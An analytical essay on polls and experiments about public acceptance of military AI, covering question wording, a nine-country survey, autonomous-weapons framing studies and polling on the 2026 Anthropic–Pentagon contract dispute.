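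Sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. ARI's pollsters told people that "some experts warn" of unprecedented government surveillance, then asked how concerned they were, and three-quarters said they were very or somewhat concerned. ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026) shows that the group was campaigning at the time over a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Sponsors on the other side have interests too. The Reagan Institute's survey advisers include the head of the aerospace industry's trade association and a senior counsellor at Maven's developer, Palantir. These interests are a reason to read the exact question before accepting a headline, though they don't make a result wrong.

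Headlines often leave out people with no opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13 per cent did not take a side on AI target selection, and excluding them raises support from 36 to 41 per cent. The share with no opinion can be much larger on more technical questions. In a 2025 Gallup survey, between 20 and 32 per cent of Americans did not know whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of various military operations.

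### How Gallup's wording changed the result

The same Gallup survey, conducted with the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, shows how much one added condition can change an answer. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent supported US development and 32 per cent opposed it. Strong support rose from 12 to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, which gives the sample as 3,128 adults surveyed between 25 April and 5 May 2025.

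The rise in support is poor evidence of greater trust because, as in the officer surveys, a rival's weapons give people a reason to want similar ones but not to trust them.

A defence ministry could accurately cite the 53 per cent, and a campaign against autonomous weapons the 48 per cent. Each figure describes public opinion under a particular assumption. The second question may seem closer to reality to anyone who believes that rivals are already building these weapons. Many Americans probably believe this, since 87 per cent in the same survey thought a foreign government was at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within twenty years, but many of them evidently didn't apply that belief when they answered the first question.

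In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, support for putting more AI into military systems also rose, from 27 to 38 per cent, after people heard that experts thought it could give the United States an advantage, Liberty Nation reports. Experiments that randomly vary such information can measure its effect more reliably.

### Six uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey of attitudes to different military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fieldwork ran from late January to 2 March 2026. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses beforehand.

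Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so the survey measures acceptance. The first three uses in the table are non-lethal and the last three are connected with lethal force. Within each set, the researchers intended each use to give the AI more autonomy than the one before. The last column is the simple average of the nine countries' results.

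| What the AI does | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
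| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

People accepted most uses of military AI with reservations, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least accepted use in every country. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The error makes little difference, because 53 of the 54 country averages are also above 4. The exception is Britain's average of 3.89 for the autonomous weapon. The researchers describe this as below the midpoint, which is correct only if the midpoint is 4. The margin of error is about 0.14, so average British opinion could also be neutral.

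An average above 4 doesn't mean that most people approve, or that they agree with each other. For the autonomous weapon, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.94 in Britain and 1.97 in the United States. Opinion was therefore about as divided as if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven ratings, which would give a standard deviation of 2.

Autonomy seems to matter much more when the AI uses lethal force. Among the non-lethal uses, autonomous jamming drones scored 0.06 points lower than AI that recommends evacuation routes. Among the lethal uses, the autonomous weapon scored 0.42 points lower than AI that suggests attack options. This is consistent with people objecting to machines killing without a person's approval. But the autonomous weapon is also the only one of the six systems explicitly described as destroying anything, so some of the gap may come from the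 destruction itself.

The question's wording may also have made the autonomous weapon more acceptable. It describes a "defence system" that attacks "enemy units" on a battlefield, which some people may picture as shooting down missiles or drones. A weapon sent to hunt people in a town would probably have scored lower. In the same survey, Americans' agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated this weapon's appropriateness at 4.31. People can agree strongly with a general principle and still accept a system that seems to break it, especially if the description does not mention people dying.

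The share of people who answered "cannot assess" to all six questions ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. These people were more likely to oppose lethal autonomy on principle and to see few benefits in AI. The country averages include only people who gave a rating, so they probably overstate acceptance. In France, 674 of 1,000 people rated the autonomous weapon, giving it 4.42 on average. If the other 326 had given it a 3, the average would have been 3.96, just below the midpoint. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically only for their analysis of what predicts support.

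### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people judge military AI mainly as AI, as a moral question about machines that kill, or as military power. The table shows how much ratings differ for each extra point on a seven-point attitude scale, in a regression that adjusts for the other attitudes.

| Attitude | Average of all six uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
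| Sees AI as beneficial to society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Accepts the use of military force (hawkishness) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Sees AI as risky to society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Has confidence in the international order | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy on principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Seeing AI as beneficial is by far the best predictor of how people rate the six uses. Someone three points higher on that scale would rate them about 1.35 points higher on average. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicts ratings of the six uses together, but it does predict lower ratings for the autonomous weapon. People who object to autonomous weapons therefore don't seem to extend that objection to software that analyzes satellite images. The separate analysis of the autonomous weapon was not in the registered plan, though it is an obvious check.

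The researchers' benefits scale measures whether people think AI will help the economy grow, governments plan and manage crises, political parties reach voters, and humanity deal with threats to its existence. It doesn't measure everyday experience of AI, which the researchers suggest may shape opinion of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. Two of the four items concern government or security, so some overlap with opinions of military AI is unsurprising.

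The results are also correlations from a single survey, so they can't establish Jungherr's conclusion in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (2026) that shaping support for military AI means shaping how people see AI in everyday life. Optimism about technology or trust in institutions may lead people to rate both civilian and military AI highly. If so, a campaign about the benefits of civilian AI might not affect opinion of military AI.

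The positive link with perceived risk is harder to explain. Among people who see equal benefits in AI, those who see more risk are more favourable to its military use, which is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face an enemy who has it when their own country doesn't. This fits the Gallup result that support for autonomous weapons rose when other countries had them first. Another explanation is that people who see large risks think AI is powerful and so expect it to be useful in war.

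The way people answer surveys could also produce the link. Some people tend to agree with most statements or choose high numbers. They would score high on benefits, risks and support even if the three opinions were unrelated. This habit could also explain why confidence in the international order had a positive link with support when the researchers had predicted a negative one. Ipsos removed people who rushed or gave identical answers throughout, but that would not catch people with a milder tendency. Adding statements that play down AI's risks would help test this, because people who agree with everything would agree with those too.

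### Comparing countries

Differences between countries account for about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, and differences between people within countries account for the rest. Knowing that someone is Finnish or Spanish therefore reveals little about their opinion of it. Controlling for attitudes such as optimism about AI and hawkishness reduces the variation between countries by nearly half.

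Some of the remaining variation in attitudes may reflect international politics. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more favourable to military AI. In the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States more were more favourable. These links are small, at most 0.06 points for each point of trust, and the researchers looked for them only after planning the main study.

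Average support across the six uses ranged from 4.61 in Britain to 5.39 in China, but that doesn't establish that the Chinese public is more favourable. People with the same opinion may choose different numbers in different countries because of translation or local habits in answering surveys. Respondents in China may also be reluctant to criticise their armed forces. The overall score failed the researchers' test of whether it has the same meaning in every country. Separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses passed narrowly, so even those country averages are approximate. The finding that fully autonomous lethal force ranks last in every country is firmer, because it compares answers within each country.

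The survey covers internet users in nine places, none of which is an active war zone. It leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where people may have more direct reasons to care about military AI.

### Two American results that seem to conflict

In the nine-country survey, Americans gave AI that identifies possible air-strike targets an average rating of 4.85 out of 7, which suggests acceptance. A few weeks later, Quinnipiac University found that 51 per cent of Americans opposed AI selecting military targets. The 21 per cent of Americans who gave no rating in the first survey can't account for the difference on their own. Even if all of them had chosen 1, the lowest rating, the average would have been just above the midpoint of 4.

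The Quinnipiac and Ipsos questions differ in ways that probably matter. Software that identifies possible targets leaves the choice to a person, while software that selects targets may not. People can also find something appropriate without supporting it. Quinnipiac telephoned people at random, while Ipsos polled people who had signed up for online surveys. Quinnipiac also polled after newspapers had reported on AI's role in the US strikes on Iran. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by randomly giving half of one sample a question with the word "identify" and the other half the same question with "select".

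## What changes public confidence

Randomized experiments can show how opinions of military AI respond to new information. Most concern fully autonomous weapons, and most respondents were American.

### Soldiers' lives, rivals and mistakes

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested Human Rights Watch's claim that "killer robots" repel the public. The claim matters in law because the Martens Clause, a passage in treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the public conscience, and campaigners use it to argue for a ban. Carpenter found that most Americans opposed such weapons, as did most military personnel in the survey. Carpenter writes in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that people who weren't sure leaned towards caution.

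Michael Horowitz then asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question with added context, in an experiment published in Research & Politics in 2016. Opposition weakened when the weapons would protect American soldiers or when rivals were developing them. At a later talk, covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries already have the technology. Gallup's 2025 survey showed a similar shift.

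Carpenter objected that these scenarios prime people to weigh costs and benefits rather than consult their conscience. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, called Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" but defended the experiment. One of Horowitz's own findings partly supports the objection. People were more willing to deploy autonomous weapons when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. But a question without context also has a bias, because it leaves out the claim that the weapon protects soldiers, which a government that wanted it would certainly make to voters. Carpenter's survey is the better guide to public opinion before a government makes that claim, while Horowitz's experiment better indicates how people may respond to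 it.

Information about error rates also affects public confidence. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf told Americans how likely an autonomous weapon was to hit the wrong target compared with one that a person operates. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that people were initially averse to the autonomous weapon but soon came to favour it when it was less likely to misidentify targets. Explicitly mentioning who would be responsible, or the indignity of automated killing, had little effect.

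Campaigners emphasize dignity. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warning that remote weapons reduce people "to data points". The experiment suggests that a reminder of this changes few people's views, but it doesn't show that few people care, because someone who already objects to automated killing has no reason to object more after reading a sentence about it.

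These experiments often cast terrorists as the targets, which might have inflated approval. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied both the enemy and the risk of error. The risk affected support but the type of enemy did not, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* This finding makes the earlier result more convincing. However, both experiments presented the error rate as a fact, whereas in real life people would have to trust a figure from a government or a manufacturer.

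### Whose opinion can change

Two people may both tell a pollster that they oppose autonomous weapons, one because machines should never decide to kill and the other because the machine might hit a school bus. A better safety record could win over the second person but not the first. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on how strongly they hold a moral conviction and whether they are concerned about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In a 2020 version, they suggested that attitudes to a new technology may reflect doubts about whether it works as much as moral qualms.

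The mix of moral and practical objections matters for predicting opinion. Suppose 50 per cent of the public opposes a weapon, 10 per cent on moral grounds and 40 per cent because of concerns about results. A reliable weapon could in principle cut opposition to 10 per cent. If the proportions were reversed, it could cut opposition only to 40 per cent. Supporters can change their minds too, and someone who backs a weapon because it is accurate has good reason to stop after a disastrous strike.

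In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how the work was divided between a person and a machine. Moving from full human control to full machine autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. People also blamed the operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the machine had more autonomy.

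It is reasonable to blame an operator less for something they didn't control. But the measure covers only the operator, so it doesn't show whether people instead blamed the commander, the manufacturer or nobody. The finding on reliability also fits the nine-country survey, where fully autonomous lethal force was the least accepted use of AI, because people can think a machine works as well as a person and still not want it to kill on its own.

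Support can also rise without trust. Kreps et al. (2023) found that Americans' support for using AI exceeded their trust in it, most of all in police surveillance. They attribute the gap to a fear of missing out, hope that later versions will be more trustworthy, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, and an expectation of greater efficiency. A government could gain support by appealing to several of these without improving the present system, and that support would be weak evidence of public confidence.

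### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute brought some of these questions into the news. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. In January Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

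Hegseth argues that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions, and that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

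On 3 March Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days. Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it.

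On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which labels Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found Hegseth's concern reasonable, citing the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

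Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). For now, Anthropic has not accepted the new term, and the Pentagon has court approval to exclude Claude from its own systems.

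The contract determines who sets the limits on how the military uses the AI. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out two uses even if they were legal. An "any lawful use" term leaves the limits to legislation and the Pentagon's own rules, which require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons but don't ban them. Whether members of the public find that reassuring depends on how much they trust the officials and whether they think a private company should have a veto. The courts considered whether Hegseth's decisions were lawful, but did not test how reliable Claude is, with or without the restrictions.

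### What the polls on the dispute found

Pollsters asked about the dispute several times within three weeks. Morning Consult ran one poll for the think tank ITIF, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), and another, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. YouGov polled with The Economist, and Change Research published its own survey, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

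| Poll | Date and sample | Company may set limits | Military should have access | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 18% took neither side |
| YouGov | March | 44% | 25% | 31% took neither side |
| Change Research, general question | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | 42% | 17% | 23% wanted a compromise |
| Change Research, Anthropic or Hegseth | Same survey | 47% | 31% | 21% not sure |
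| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | 41% would have the government negotiate limits | 12% would require access | 16% would ban the company, 31% not sure |

More people favoured limits than full access in every poll. Because the polls had different sponsors and wording, this is good evidence that the public prefers limits. The size of the lead is much less certain. Only 12 per cent chose to compel the company when they could also choose to negotiate, while 29 per cent chose full access when the choice was between that and company limits.

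Republican opinion varied most. In the ITIF poll, 43 per cent of Republicans would let companies restrict the use of their technology, while YouGov found 24 per cent on a similar question. When Change Research named the two sides, 14 per cent of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62 per cent with Hegseth. Naming a Republican cabinet member may have turned a question about AI into one about party loyalty. The later polls also came after Anthropic's refusal, so some Republicans may have changed their minds as the dispute developed.

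In the ITIF poll, 56 per cent of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the Anthropic dispute, yet 47 per cent of the whole sample called penalising the company government overreach. Among people aware of the dispute, the figure was 50 per cent. If "aware" means the 44 per cent who had heard more than "not much", about 45 per cent of the rest must have given the same answer. Respondents who had heard little or nothing were mostly reacting to the pollster's description of the dispute.

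People can support a company's limits without trusting the company. In ITIF's poll, 14 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies most on AI decisions, and 14 per cent trusted the military most. By September, according to Quinnipiac University, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may support a company's limits only because they want someone to check the government. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61 per cent had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it.

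The same poll found that 73 per cent support requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill, while 12 per cent oppose this. But when the pollsters asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29 per cent agreed and 57 per cent disagreed. Some people seem to want human approval as a rule but would still accept exceptions. Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, notes that the sponsor's president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The ITIF result is similar, however, with 79 per cent saying that a human should always make the final decision.

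### Did the dispute or the Iran war change opinion?

There is no good evidence that either changed public confidence. To show a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question about military AI before and after, and none of these polls did that. Gallup's 48 per cent opposed in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 51 per cent in March 2026 don't show a change, because Gallup asked about developing autonomous weapons and Quinnipiac about selecting targets.

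Quinnipiac did repeat some general questions. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, and was 53 per cent in September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, so worries about work may explain much of the change. Trust in the information that AI provides hardly moved, which may suggest that neither the war nor the dispute badly damaged confidence in AI as a whole.

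Polls could still have missed a modest change in opinion of military AI. If two polls each had Quinnipiac's margin of error of 3.3 points, their results would have to differ by nearly 5 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Pollsters who want to detect the effect of the next war should start asking a fixed set of questions now.

### Do official assurances work?

Governments have several ways to reassure the public about military AI. There is little evidence on whether each one raises confidence, or whether it gives people a good reason to be confident.

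**Promises of human control** match what people want. In an October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the vast majority of Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That does not mean they would believe an official who promised it. Zwald and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of such a promise, but their study presented human control to respondents as a settled fact. Human control made little difference to how reliable the system seemed, but it raised interpersonal trust.

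The most prominent recent promise came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

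These statements give the public very little to rely on. A person counts as "involved" whether they study each strike for ten minutes before approving it or switch on a weapon and walk away. Neither government has to show anyone which of these it means, and checking would be hard anyway because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Promising human involvement also won't do much to reassure people who worry more about humans using AI to do harm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about this, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI doing harm.

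**Published principles** give people something to compare with what the military does, but they are weak grounds for confidence on their own. In Lushenko's experiment, regulation raised senior officers' trust, but those officers were judging rules they assumed were in force, and the public may react differently to a list of values on a website. The Pentagon's principles had been public for years when officials on some AI projects told GAO that their requirements didn't align with them, so the public learned far more from GAO's audit than from the principles.

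**Casualty reporting** matters because the risk of hitting the wrong people seems to move public opinion most. If people respond to real figures as they did to those in the Prague experiments, a low error rate would raise support and a high one would reduce it. No experiment described here tested a military's own casualty report, which people might not believe.

Casualty figures also need context. Suppose a military reports that strikes planned with AI killed 20 civilians in a year and other strikes killed 40. If there were 200 strikes with AI and 800 without, the strikes with AI had the higher death rate, 10 per 100 strikes compared with 5, despite the lower total. The software may not be at fault, because commanders may have used it mostly in towns. A useful report would give the number of strikes, the kind of place each one hit and what the AI did, and would include deaths that outside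 monitors found and the military missed.

**Independent review** has the most promising polling. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted body in the ITIF poll, though only 22 per cent chose it and 25 per cent weren't sure whom to trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Neither result shows that a favourable review would make people more confident in a particular weapon. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) is the nearest experiment, but it concerned states that restrain their drone strikes, alone or with others, and not inspectors' reports on software.

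A review is worth more when the reviewer might reject the system. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems are good enough to field. A strict reviewer approves 45 of the 50 good systems and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so an approved system has a 75 per cent chance of being good. If a reviewer approves everything, that chance stays at 50 per cent. For their reviews to be worth much, reviewers need access to classified results, the freedom to choose their own test cases and the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The Pentagon's test office has lost about half its staff, which makes this kind of review harder to provide.

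### Secrecy and public relations

Armed forces have serious reasons not to publish everything. An enemy that learns what the software misses can exploit those gaps. Figures on how quickly a system finds targets can reveal what its sensors can detect, and a full account of one mistaken strike may expose an informant. Even an honest military may therefore be unable to give the public the evidence that would best justify its claims.

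Critics answer that reassurance without disclosure is public relations, because a ministry can call its testing rigorous and its oversight robust whether or not the system works. Such statements don't help citizens judge whether it does. Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment as effectively as it protects soldiers from the enemy, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it is serving. Senator Warren's office made a version of this argument when it pressed for unclassified test reports.

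The critics are right to distrust assurances that nothing could contradict, and governments tend to withhold more than the case for secrecy justifies. It justifies withholding the conditions in which a system fails, and probably its detailed error rates while it is in service. It is much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing that a system met a threshold set beforehand, that officials waived a review, or how many civilians died in a campaign that ended two years ago. For information that must stay secret, the public has to depend on people with security clearances, and it has more reason to do so if they have sometimes reported failures.

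Researchers could test whether disclosure helps people judge military AI, as its supporters hope. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered for May 2026 with about 1,500 Americans, varies who governs decisions made by AI, including decisions about autonomous weapons. A further experiment could vary both the assurance and the facts. Half the respondents would read only a minister's promise, and the other half would also read an inspector's findings, with some receiving good findings and others bad ones. Disclosure would be helping people judge the system if good findings raised their confidence and bad findings lowered it. If confidence rose whatever the inspector found, the report would be promoting the system without helping people judge it.
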